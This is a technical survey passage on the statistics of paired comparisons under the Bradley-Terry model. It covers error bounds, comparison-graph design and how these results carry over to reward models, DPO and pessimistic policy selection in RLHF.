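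In the earlier example with three options and ten comparisons per pair, the fitted probabilities were 0.709 for A over B, 0.609 for B over C and 0.791 for A over C. With β = 1, the three resistances are 0.48, 0.42 and 0.60. The route from A to C through B has a resistance of 0.48 + 0.42 = 0.90. Combining it in parallel with the direct wire gives a resistance of 1/(1/0.60 + 1/0.90) = 0.36. The standard error of A's lead over C is the square root of this, 0.60, compared with 0.78 from the direct comparisons alone. The estimated lead was 1.33, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.15 to 2.5. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take about 360 comparisons per pair.

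Han, Luo and Xu also tested these intervals on the real schedule of 124,005 tennis matches among 1,076 players. They simulated the results from known rewards a thousand times. For nine pairs of players, four of which had never played each other, the 95% intervals contained the true gap in 93.6% to 96.4% of the simulations. This supports the formula but not the model, because the results were simulated from the model itself.

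This analysis assumes a fixed number of options. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, warn that the classical theory does not directly apply when the number of options grows with the data. However, Gao, Shen and Zhang (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, derive similar error formulas for large numbers of options under extra conditions.

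### Finding out which option is better

Often one needs only the sign of a gap. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves a lower bound on the number of labels needed to determine it by any method of analysis. The bound is for a test that distinguishes a gap of δ from a gap of −δ, with an error probability of at most α in both cases.

The proof measures how different the labels look under the two hypotheses. Suppose the true gap is δ. A win for x is then more probable than it would be if the gap were −δ, and the logarithm of the ratio is βδ. For a loss, the logarithm is −βδ. Wins have probability p = σ(βδ), so the average is

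D = (2p − 1)βδ = βδ·tanh(βδ/2).

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D, a standard measure of how fast data from one hypothesis count against another. D is at most (βδ)²/2, and the total divergence for n independent labels is nD.

A test that meets the requirement reports "positive" with probability at least 1 − α when the gap is δ, and at most α when it is −δ. These probabilities differ by at least 1 − 2α. But by Pinsker's inequality, a general result in probability theory, no event can differ in probability by more than √(nD/2) between the two hypotheses. Hence √(nD/2) ≥ 1 − 2α, which rearranges to

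n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)²/D ≥ 4(1 − 2α)²/(β²δ²).

For a gap of 0.1 and a 5% error rate, the bound gives a minimum of 324 labels at β = 1 and 1,296 at β = 0.5. A simple majority vote needs about 1,080 and 4,330 labels, respectively, so the bound has the right dependence on β and δ but is about three times too low.

Finding the sign takes far fewer labels than measuring the size. At β = 1, estimating the same gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 40,000 labels. The difference is greater when choices are decisive. If β = 2 and the gap is 3, a single label identifies the better option 99.8% of the time, but measuring the gap to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 10,000 labels. More careful judges therefore always make the sign easier to find, but judges who are too careful make the size harder to measure.

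Xing extends the argument to picking the right reward function out of M candidates, including when each question depends on earlier answers. To make errors unlikely, the divergence summed over all labels must be at least of order log M. When the candidates predict similar choices, each label contributes divergence of order β², so a few careful judgments can provide more information than many careless ones.

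### When β is unknown

So far we have assumed that β is known. Xing is mainly concerned with the case where it is unknown, because β depends on how closely people look. Two answers may get equal numbers of votes because they are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few readers notice. Xing calls the first comparison hard because the options are close, and the second hard because the difference is hidden. In the second case, Δ is large but β is small.

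A label depends on Δ and β only through their product. That product changes at rate β as Δ changes, and at rate Δ as β changes. The information matrix for the two unknowns together is therefore

| | Gap Δ | Inverse temperature β |
|---|---|---|
| **Gap Δ** | β²p(1 − p) | βΔp(1 − p) |
| **Inverse temperature β** | βΔp(1 − p) | Δ²p(1 − p) |

The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/β, so the matrix has rank one and holds information about only one combination of the two unknowns. If Δ rises by 1% and β falls by 1%, their product stays the same to first order, and the matrix holds no information about such a change. With n labels, every entry is n times as large, but the information about this change is still zero. As n grows, the standard error of βΔ shrinks toward zero, but Δ could still be any number of the right sign.

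With 73 wins in 100 comparisons, the estimated gap is 0.99 if β = 1 but 1.99 if β = 0.5. Setting β to 1 by convention lets us compute a standard error for the gap, but that standard error doesn't include uncertainty about β.

Comparing more pairs helps somewhat if β is the same for all of them, because the ratio between two gaps then doesn't depend on β. If β varies from pair to pair in unknown ways, even the ratios can't be determined. Xing also considers a constant bias toward one option, for example because of its position on the screen. Adding this bias as a third unknown leaves the rank at one.

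### How much β differs between people

Measuring β separately requires comparisons where the true gap is known. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) made such comparisons for a different purpose in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*. They showed 25 people a target angle and then pairs of tilted lines, and asked which line was closer to the target. The lines were up to 15 degrees from the target, in steps of 5. Each person made 1,344 choices over four days, with no time limit, and earned a dollar for each correct answer in a random sample of trials. The researchers discarded about 5% of the trials, in which people had mostly looked at neither line.

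Xing reanalyzed the remaining 31,854 trials, counting each 5-degree step as one unit of Δ. A logistic curve fitted to everyone's choices together had a slope of 1.14, but the slopes for individuals ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. Because the gap is in known units, these slopes are estimates of β. At a gap of one step, the least sensitive person would choose correctly about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94%.

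This range is too wide to be due to chance. With nearly 1,300 usable trials per person, the Fisher information for β implies standard errors of roughly 0.04 for the lowest slope and 0.15 for the highest. Near an even split, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/β². With a sixfold range in β, one label from the most sensitive person therefore gives as much information as 36 from the least sensitive.

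From the same data, Xing calculates that a single label carried 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. This is partly because each side was equally likely to be correct, so a single "left" was about as likely at a small gap as at a large one.

People probably differ at least as much in how carefully they read two long answers as in how well they compare two lines, although judging angles is a different task from judging answers, and Xing acknowledges that the slopes combine attention, effort and eyesight. The quality of an answer also can't be measured independently, as an angle can. If one annotator picks x 61% of the time and another 94%, the second may be more careful or may just like x more.

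## How many comparisons a long list of items needs, 1999 to 2021

The standard errors so far assume that people judge a fixed list of options again and again, but real lists often grow. A new chess player, for example, adds results but also another unknown reward to estimate. If the number of labels per option stays the same, the reward estimates don't get more accurate as the data set grows.

Suppose people compare each new option ten times with the same reference option, all options are equally good, and β = 1. Every reward then has a standard error of 0.63, however long the list is, but a finite estimate becomes less likely as the list grows. Each new option has a 1 in 512 chance of winning or losing all ten of its comparisons, and a single option that does so violates Ford's condition. With 1,000 new options, at least one does so 86% of the time. Twenty comparisons per option would reduce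 that to 0.2%, but with a million options, reaching the same 0.2% would take about thirty. The number of comparisons per option must therefore grow with the logarithm of the list's length, and the same logarithm appears in most results on long lists.

Classical theory can also fail even when the estimates converge to the true values. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, adds a coefficient for outside influences such as home advantage. As the list grows with a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the estimates of both the rewards and the coefficient converge. But the limiting bell curve is off-center for the coefficient and centered for the rewards. Yan attributes this to their different rates of convergence. Every comparison helps to estimate the coefficient, so its standard error shrinks quickly, and even a small bias is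 large relative to that error.

From here on, N is the number of options, n is the total number of comparisons, and R is the highest reward minus the lowest. Each option is in 2n/N comparisons on average.

### Simons and Yao's round robin

In 1999 the statisticians Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao proved that the largest error among all N rewards shrinks to zero as the list grows, provided every pair is compared the same fixed number of times. Even one comparison per pair is enough, because each option has N − 1 opponents and so gains labels as N increases.

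Their proof limits how much the options can differ in strength. Let M = e^(βR) be the ratio of the greatest strength to the smallest. According to Bong and Rinaldo, Simons and Yao assumed that M grows more slowly than √(N/log N) to prove that a finite estimate exists, although their argument works up to N/log N. Some such limit is needed because the estimate is finite only if the strongest option loses at least once. If that option is M times as strong as every other, it loses only about N/M comparisons on average in a single round robin, and it may well lose none if M is close to N.

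Simons and Yao also found the limiting distribution of the errors. The information in x's own comparisons, I_x, is x's diagonal entry in the information matrix. In the form that Gao and colleagues give, the error in x's reward approaches a normal distribution with variance 1/I_x when the rewards sum to zero. The variance of the gap between x and y is then approximately 1/I_x + 1/I_y, which is much simpler to compute than the inverse of the whole information matrix. In the electrical analogy, so many routes join any two options that almost all the resistance between x and y lies in the wires attached to them.

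With 101 equally good options, β = 1 and one comparison per pair, each I_x is 100/4 = 25, so the estimated gap between any two options has a standard error of 0.28. Their one direct comparison could not give a finite estimate by itself. Nearly all the information about the gap comes from the two options' results against the other 99.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, note that a constant number of labels per pair is also enough for the relative error in the strengths to vanish. But comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 options means labeling 499,500 pairs, and later researchers asked how many pairs they could skip.

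### Random pairs and average error

The number of comparisons needed depends on what kind of error matters. The *average error* is the square root of the mean squared error over all options, while the *worst error* is the largest error in any single reward. If one reward in 1,000 is off by 3 and the rest are exact, the average error is only 0.09. A further goal is to recover the exact ranking, which is guaranteed if the worst error is less than half the smallest gap between any two options' rewards.

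If one picks pairs at random from a list of N options, some options will probably not appear in any pair until there are about ½N·log N pairs, or 3,450 for a list of 1,000. No method can estimate the reward of an option that nobody has compared, so random designs need at least about this many pairs.

Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, showed that a number of comparisons of this order is nearly enough. In their method, a marker moves at random between options. From x, it moves to an opponent y with probability proportional to y's share of wins against x, and otherwise stays at x. The long-run share of time the marker spends at each option is the estimate of that option's strength. This works because the flow from x to y is proportional to γ_x·γ_y/(γ_x + γ_y) when the marker's time is divided according to the true strengths. This expression is symmetric in x and y, so the flows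 in the two directions cancel.

For random pairs, the relative error in the strengths is at most a constant times

M^(5/2)·√(log N/labels per option).

If M stays fixed, the error therefore goes to zero whenever the total number of comparisons grows faster than N·log N. The theorem establishes a rate but is not useful for planning a data set. For 1,000 options, guaranteeing its bound with 99% probability would require comparing each option with more than 4,400 others, and only 999 exist. In simulations with 400 options, the method was about as accurate as maximum likelihood.

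A small average error in the estimated strengths can also hide large mistakes about weak options. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2026) describe an example of this kind in *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time*. Suppose three options have strengths of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the estimates are 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005. The overall relative error is below 1%, but the second option's predicted chance of beating the third is 75% when it should be 50%.

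Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, measured the error in the rewards themselves and analyzed maximum likelihood. With β = 1, random pairs and rewards confined to a known range R, they proved that the average error is very likely to be at most

4(1 + e^R)²·√(N·log N/n).

They also proved a lower bound on the average error of any method. They imagined an oracle that reveals how much each option seemed to be worth on each occasion, instead of only which one the person chose. Even with this extra information, the average error is at least of order √(N/n). At least order N comparisons are therefore necessary, and order N·log N are sufficient.

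### Which pairs to compare

Shah and colleagues removed the remaining logarithm for well-connected designs and showed how the error depends on the comparison graph. They assumed that the pairs were chosen in advance and that the rewards lay in a known range.

Their bound uses the graph's Laplacian matrix L. This is the information matrix of the previous section with each link weighted only by its share of the n comparisons. For any list of errors v, one number per option, the matrix gives

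vᵀLv = the average of (v_x − v_y)² over all comparisons.

This average measures how visible the errors are in the data, since comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. If every error is the same, the average is zero. Such errors only shift the zero point of the rewards, which is harmless, and they account for the smallest eigenvalue of L, which is always 0. The second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂, is the smallest value of the average when the errors sum to zero and their squares sum to 1, so it measures how visible the hardest-to-detect pattern of errors is. If the graph splits into two unconnected groups, λ₂ is 0, because one group's rewards can all be too high by the same amount without any comparison showing it.

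Shah and colleagues proved that the expected total squared error under maximum likelihood is at most

C·N/(β²λ₂n),

where C depends only on βR. The eigenvalues of L always sum to 2, so λ₂ can't exceed 2/(N − 1), and the best total this bound can give is of order N²/n. They also proved that no method and no choice of pairs can improve on that order.

The effect of the design is easiest to see when the total number of comparisons is the same. Suppose there are 100 equally good options, β = 1 and n = 99,000. In a *chain*, people compare each option only with the next one in line. In a *star*, they compare every option with one central option, and in a *complete graph* they compare every pair. The information matrix gives these standard errors:

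| | Chain | Star | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 99 | 99 | 4,950 |
| Labels per pair | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| λ₂ | 0.00001 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Average error of the rewards | 0.26 | 0.063 | 0.044 |
| Standard error of the gap between the two most distant options | 0.63 | 0.089 | 0.063 |

The estimated gap between neighbors in the chain has a standard error of 0.063, the same as in the complete graph. But comparing the first option with the last means adding up 99 estimated gaps, and their errors accumulate. In the star, no two options are more than two links apart. If the list doubles in length while n stays the same, the mean squared error roughly doubles in the star and the complete graph, but quadruples in the chain.

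For the chain, Shah and colleagues showed only that the total squared error is between orders N³/n and N⁴/n. The upper bound comes from treating every pattern of errors as equally hard to detect as the worst one. The calculation for equal options gives N³/n, and Bong and Rinaldo report that later work by Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama achieves this rate in general when the range is bounded.

Dense comparisons within groups don't make up for weak links between them. A graph of two large groups, with every pair compared inside each group but only one pair compared across them, does about as badly as a chain. Shah and colleagues show that a sparse but well-mixed graph, in which each option has a constant number of opponents, reaches the same rate as a complete graph. They recommend it when there are too few comparisons to cover every pair. The star is less robust than it appears in the table,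 because every comparison includes the central option. If that option is better than the others by 3, the comparisons are so lopsided that each label carries less than a fifth of the information it would carry if the two options were equal.

Real schedules can be far from well mixed. Fang and colleagues calculate the second eigenvalue of a Laplacian adjusted for how many comparisons each option has. It was 0.67 for a simulated random graph with 1,000 options, but only 0.05 for about 125,000 professional tennis matches among 1,103 players. The tennis data had over seven times as many comparisons, but players from different eras seldom meet, so the network is clustered in time.

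### Worst errors and the top of the list

A small average error does not ensure that the best options are ranked at the top. In 2019 Chen, Fan, Ma and Wang studied this problem for random pairs, using both Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood with a penalty on large rewards. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, both methods have a mean squared error of order 1/(labels per option) and a worst squared error of order log N/(labels per option), provided that βR stays bounded. No method can improve on either rate.

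The logarithm appears because the largest of many errors is bigger than a typical one. Among N normal errors with the same standard error, the largest is usually near √(2·log N) standard errors. That is 3.7 for 1,000 options and 5.3 for a million, so a list 1,000 times longer makes the largest error only about 40% larger if the number of labels per option stays the same.

This is hard to prove because all the estimates depend on each other. Bounding the error in x's reward requires showing that its opponents' errors don't align with x's own results, which helped produce those errors. The proof does this by refitting the model without any of x's comparisons. The opponents' rewards in this second fit are independent of x's results, and they hardly differ from the original estimates because x is only one opponent among many. Fang and colleagues call this *leave-one-out* analysis and credit later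 work with extending it to maximum likelihood without a penalty.

If every estimated reward is accurate to within half the gap between the K-th and the (K + 1)-th option, the estimated top K is correct. Suppose 100 options have rewards spread over a range of 2, β = 1, and a gap of 0.5 separates the top ten from the rest. The normal approximation then suggests roughly 700 labels per option. Ranking all 100 exactly takes far more labels. If their rewards are evenly spaced, neighbors are only 0.02 apart, and the same calculation gives roughly 400,000 labels per option.

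In 2020 Ruijian Han and colleagues extended Simons and Yao's approach to sparse random graphs. For the worst error to shrink, their result requires more opponents per option than Chen and colleagues' does, or about N(log N)³ comparisons in total, according to Sun and colleagues. They also proved a normal limit, but only for quite dense graphs. Gao and colleagues lowered the required density to slightly above the minimum for a connected graph. The table leaves out constants, so its figures show how the requirements grow, not how many opponents to use in practice.

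| Result for random pairs | Opponents per option | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected graph | log N | 7 | 14 |
| Worst error shrinks (Chen and colleagues) | log N | 7 | 14 |
| Worst error shrinks (Han and colleagues, 2020) | (log N)³ | 330 | 2,600 |
| Normal limit (Han and colleagues, 2020) | N^0.9 | 500 | 250,000 |
| Normal limit (Gao and colleagues) | (log N)^1.5 | 18 | 51 |

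### Temperature and the range of rewards

Most of these theorems treat βR as a constant, but their bounds depend heavily on it. For Rank Centrality, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy contains a factor of M⁵ = e^(5βR). Halving the temperature doubles βR and so squares this factor, which is about 22,000 when βR = 2 and nearly 500 million when βR = 4.

The actual errors don't necessarily behave this way. Suppose 1,000 options have rewards spread evenly over a range of 2, and the goal is an average error of 0.1 from comparing random pairs. With β = 1, the bound of Hajek and colleagues requires 55 billion comparisons, while the normal limit's variance formula gives about 230,000. Doubling β raises the bound to 26 trillion but lowers the formula's figure to 77,000. More decisive choices help here because each option has many others with similar rewards, and the outcomes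 of comparisons between them remain uncertain. Comparisons between options with very different rewards become useless, but the estimate doesn't need them.

The number of comparisons needed does grow exponentially with β if the options form two clusters separated by a wide gap, because upsets between the clusters become exponentially rarer as β grows. Shah and colleagues prove that the worst-case error is infinite if the possible rewards are unbounded.

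Bong and Rinaldo therefore used quantities that depend on the gaps between the options people actually compare, instead of the range of the whole list. They set β = 1 and replaced the Laplacian with the Fisher information matrix, which gives less weight to lopsided comparisons. They proved that if the second-smallest eigenvalue of the total information is at least 2·log N, Ford's condition fails with probability at most 2/√N. This threshold is conservative. In the opening example, with 1,000 options and one reference, it would require 56 labels per option, although 20 are enough in practice.

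Bong and Rinaldo's main example is a list of N evenly spaced options with rewards from −B to B, where people compare only options within W places of each other. B grows like √(log N), as the largest reward does when rewards come from a normal distribution. The earlier bound of Shah and colleagues requires more than e^(8√(log N))·log N labels per pair for the total squared error over the whole list to go to zero, even if people compare every option with every other. Bong and Rinaldo's bound requires only slightly more than (log N)^(5/2) labels per pair when W is of order N/√(log N). For 1,000 options, e^(8√(log N)) is about 1.4 billion and (log N)^(5/2) is about 125.

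The improvement comes from comparing only options whose rewards differ by at most 2BW/N, which stays bounded as the list grows. Upsets therefore remain common, and the wide gap between the top and the bottom is the sum of many measurable steps. Bong and Rinaldo acknowledge that this design requires some idea of the order beforehand, and suggest that this idea could come from earlier estimates as the data arrive.

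This result is consistent with the lower bound of Shah and colleagues, which no method can beat. Their upper and lower bounds match only in how they depend on N and n while B stays fixed. As B grows, the upper bound rises exponentially and the lower bound falls, and Bong and Rinaldo's result lies in the widening gap between them. A lower bound of this kind also describes the hardest rewards in the permitted range, whereas the example has one favorable arrangement.

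If the aim is to predict choices, choosing pairs as the results come in can remove the limit on the range. Chierichetti and colleagues count an estimate as accurate if it gives nearly the right choice probabilities for every subset of the list, so there is no need to measure a huge gap precisely. For a fixed accuracy, adaptive comparisons can do this with order N·log N labels, while any design fixed in advance needs at least order N²·log N. Their proof of the second bound arranges the options in closely matched pairs, with each pair far stronger than the one before it. Only comparisons within a pair are informative, and someone choosing comparisons in advance doesn't know which options are paired.

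### Why maximum likelihood is hard to beat

Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood have the same error rates on random graphs, so the rates don't show which is better. Gao and colleagues compared the exact constants. They assume that the model is true, that βR stays bounded, and that the number of opponents per option grows faster than log N for average errors, or faster than (log N)^1.5 for individual errors.

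They show that the error in each reward is approximately

(x's actual wins − x's expected wins)/(β·Σ_y n_xy·p_xy(1 − p_xy)),

where the expected wins come from the true rewards. This is the error one would get by estimating x's reward alone, with all its opponents' rewards already known. Having to estimate the opponents too makes almost no difference, because their errors are largely independent and average out. The variance of this expression is 1/I_x, so Simons and Yao's normal limit also holds on sparse graphs. The total squared error is close to the sum of 1/I_x over all options.

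Rank Centrality has a larger total error than maximum likelihood unless all the rewards are equal. If half the options have rewards 2 higher than the other half, with β = 1, Gao and colleagues' formulas imply that its squared error is about 31% larger, so it needs about 31% more comparisons for the same accuracy. In their simulations with 1,000 to 5,000 options and one label per compared pair, the errors of both methods closely matched the formulas.

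Gao and colleagues then prove that no method can do better than maximum likelihood in the limit as the list grows. A method that ignores the data and always reports one particular list of rewards has no error if that list happens to be true, so they judge each method by its worst expected error over a small neighborhood of possible rewards, slightly wider than the typical error of a single estimate. A fixed answer does badly by this measure because it is wrong almost everywhere in the neighborhood. For every method, the worst expected total squared error is at least the same sum of 1/I_x, up to a factor that approaches 1 as the list grows. Maximum likelihood attains this minimum, which makes it *locally minimax optimal*.

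## From lists of items to reward models, 2017 to 2023

The bounds for unstructured lists assume that each option has its own reward and appears in many comparisons. Neither assumption suits language models, which generate new answers, and a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Even the answers in its training data usually appear in only one comparison. If each had a separate reward, the estimated reward gap in those pairs would be infinite.

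The solution is to make the reward a function r(s, x) of the prompt s and the answer x, with parameters that all answers share. Each comparison then also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to Springall, who in 1973 made the reward a weighted sum of known features. Sports analysts use the same approach to rate a new team from its lineup before it has played. For a language model, the features come from an *embedding*, the list of numbers the network uses internally to represent a prompt and an answer.

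### The loss and the scale of the rewards

Christiano and colleagues used a neural network to give each moment of a video clip a reward, and added these up to get r(x) for the whole clip x. If the human preferred x to y, the loss was −log P(x ≻ y), with

P(x ≻ y) = 0.9·σ(r(x) − r(y)) + 0.05.

The constants come from assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random, in which case half the answers would favor x. This assumption limits the influence of mistakes. If the predicted gap is 10 and the human picks the worse clip, the loss on that label would be about 10 under the plain logistic formula, but here it can't exceed −log 0.05, or 3.0.

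The formula omits β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. Christiano and colleagues considered the resulting scale arbitrary. After fitting, they shifted the rewards to a mean of 0 and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. For the games, this let them reuse the training settings that suited the real scores. But a gap of 1 in the rescaled rewards no longer corresponded to preference odds of e to 1.

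Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. Labelers ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, describe how this loss splits each ranking of K answers into K(K − 1)/2 pairs:

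loss = −Σ log σ(r(s, w) − r(s, l)).

The sum covers every pair in every ranking, with w ranked above l. They note that one could divide the rewards by a temperature, which they set to 1.

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats the pairs as independent, although the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers all come from one judgment. Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges if people rank by repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers as the best, with probability proportional to e^r. With enough data, maximizing the likelihood of the full ranking gives a more accurate estimate, and in their simulations the advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four.

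The scale matters again when developers use the rewards to train the language model. They usually maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the weight of the penalty.

### The same likelihood without a reward model

Direct preference optimization makes use of this penalty. Call its weight b instead of the usual β. A *policy* π gives the probability π(x|s) of each answer x to a prompt s, and π_ref is the starting model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the policy that best trades reward against drift is

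π(x|s) = π_ref(x|s)·e^(r(s, x)/b)/Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(s, x) = b·log(π(x|s)/π_ref(x|s)) + b·log Z(s).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry likelihood leaves only the policy's probabilities, so one can train the policy directly by maximum likelihood.

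For example, if b = 0.1, a predicted preference of 88% requires a reward gap of 2, so training has to multiply the winner's probability relative to the loser's by e^20, or about 485 million. Spread over 200 words, that is an increase of about 10% per word.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method performs as well as or better than earlier methods with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well a policy trained this way generalizes to unfamiliar prompts compared with one trained on an explicit reward. As with fitted rewards, an answer that wins all its comparisons has no finite estimate unless something limits the network or its training.

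### An error bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues analyze the simplest reward function that generalizes, r(s, x) = θ·φ(s, x). Here φ(s, x) is a known list of d features and θ is a list of d unknown weights. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ c·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n)).

The symbols are:

- θ̂ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ* the true weights, n the number of comparisons and c an unspecified constant.
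- Σ is the average of zzᵀ over all comparisons, where z is the difference between the two answers' features.
- ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv) is the norm that measures the error.
- γ = 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), where R is the widest reward gap that the assumptions allow.

They assume upper bounds on the lengths of θ and φ, and R is twice the product of these bounds. The exponents in their lemma contain R/2, but the proof requires R. If some combinations of features never differ between compared answers, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ, which adds a term to the error.

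The product of z and θ̂ − θ* is the error in one pair's predicted reward gap, so ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error of the gaps over all compared pairs. If each option has its own feature, Σ is the Laplacian L of the comparison graph, and the result reduces to the one by Shah and colleagues for lists. It improves on theirs by replacing the number of options with the number of features d, so a million answers with 1,000 features need no more comparisons than 10,000 answers with the same features, provided the reward is linear in them.

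The proof obtains the bound by dividing the slope of the log-likelihood by its curvature. At the true weights, the slope is an average of n independent errors with mean zero, so its size is about √(d/n). The curvature is at least γ times Σ, because γ is the value of p(1 − p) at the widest possible gap.

The factor 1/γ grows roughly like e^R. It is 9.5 for R = 2, 57 for R = 4 and 2,980 for R = 8. The number of comparisons n has to grow with the square of 1/γ, so doubling R from 4 to 8 multiplies the required n by about 2,800. If β differs from 1, βR replaces R, so a lower temperature makes the bound worse. As with lists, the actual errors can be much smaller than the bound.

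### Why an accurate estimate can give a bad policy

The norm measures errors only on the pairs people compared, weighting each pair by how often they compared it. A policy that maximizes estimated reward selects from all answers, including those with little comparison data.

Suppose answer A has a true reward of 1, and B and C have 0. People compare A with B 10,000 times and A with C once, and the analyst limits every estimated reward gap to 4. C wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the estimate puts C ahead of A by 4, when C is actually 1 behind. The root-mean-square error is still only about 0.05, because this error of 5 affects one comparison in 10,001. But the policy picks C and gets 1 less reward than it would with A. Its expected loss is therefore 0.27, and more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

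Zhu and colleagues prove that, in an example with linear rewards and four answers, the policy based on maximum likelihood has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1, even though the estimate converges in the norm.

Their solution is a *pessimistic* estimate, which judges each policy by the lowest average reward consistent with the data. Let f be the error bound above, φ_π the average features of the policy's answers and v the features of a reference answer. They pick the policy that maximizes

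θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f·‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π − v)‖.

The second term is a penalty that grows when the policy's answers differ from the reference in ways the comparisons rarely covered. In the example, with A as the reference, A's penalty is zero and B's shrinks like 1/√n. C's penalty doesn't shrink, because C's share of the comparisons falls as fast as the estimate improves elsewhere, so C's lucky win no longer decides the choice.

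The loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times f·‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ_π* − v)‖, where π* is the best policy. The data therefore need to cover the best answers well, but not every bad one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that when coverage is good, no method can achieve a loss of smaller order than √(d/n). In simulations of their four-answer example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero while the ordinary policy kept failing. These results assume that one true reward applies to everyone, so they don't show which policy is best for a population whose preferences differ.

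The exact penalty is impractical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Ouyang and colleagues' penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near answers like those in the data. Another solution is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model only on early clips of the game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless volleys. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns.

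### Neural networks and getting only the order right

Real reward models aren't linear in fixed features, because training also changes the network that computes them. Zhu and colleagues have a bound for nonlinear rewards, but it contains a term that doesn't vanish as n grows. Sun and colleagues prove convergence for a neural network on top of a fixed embedding, assuming that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding and that few comparisons are very lopsided. Training must also come close to the lowest possible loss. The divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities then shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, like

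n^(−m/(m + d)),

where d is the length of the embedding and m is larger for smoother rewards and less lopsided comparisons. If m = 4 and d = 10, ten times as many comparisons cut the bound roughly in half. If d = 2,000, a more realistic length, they cut it by 0.5%. The theorem therefore shows that the method works eventually but can't explain why it works with tens of thousands of comparisons. Wide reward gaps also remain hard to measure, as they are for a fixed list.

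Sun and colleagues then question whether the gaps between rewards are necessary. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to put them in the right order, and any increasing function of the true reward does that. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer wins, without the opponent as an input, and using the predicted log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how often an answer beats a random opponent.

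They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels also mostly agrees with the true order. But the guarantee is weak. If 5% of the labels are wrong, it ensures the right order for at most about 11% of pairs, fewer than guessing would get right. The right order is also not enough when developers train a policy with a drift penalty, because the best policy in the formula above depends on e^(r/b). Stretching the gaps between rewards changes that policy even if the order stays the same.

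The evidence for the classifier comes mainly from more than 12,000 experimental setups. Sun and colleagues varied the language model (six versions), the data set (one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness), the sampling method, the number of labels, the label error rate and the type of reward model. They ran each combination with five random seeds. They used published reward models in place of human annotators and added errors according to σ(βΔ). Values of β from 0.5 to 10 gave error rates from 38% down to 5%. To test a trained reward model, they had it pick the best of 500 answers and checked the simulated annotator's score for that answer.

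The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The experiment is a fair test of how the methods handle random errors, but its simulated annotators all shared a single reward, while real annotators also disagree systematically.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the label nearly random. If the rewards of such answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, annotators with β = 1 label only 67% of pairs correctly, and those with β = 2 label 78% correctly. Mixing prompts widens the typical gap in reward, so annotators label more pairs correctly. In the experiments, mixing prompts improved the reward models,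 most of all when answers to the same prompt were similar. However, a program that scores everything on one scale can easily compare a poem with an answer to a tax question, while people may find this much harder.

### Margin and connectivity

Accuracy on new pairs depends on how large the true gaps are and on how well the training comparisons cover the pairs that matter. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this into a bound for any class of reward functions. They call the true reward gap of a pair its *margin*. The *connectivity* λ of a data set compares two ways of measuring how much two reward functions f and g differ:

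λ = the minimum over f and g of (mean squared difference in gaps on training pairs)/(variance of f − g on test answers).

If λ is small, two reward functions can agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree widely on the test answers. For a list of options, λ is equivalent to the second-smallest eigenvalue λ₂ of the comparison graph. For linear rewards, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a feature covariance matrix.

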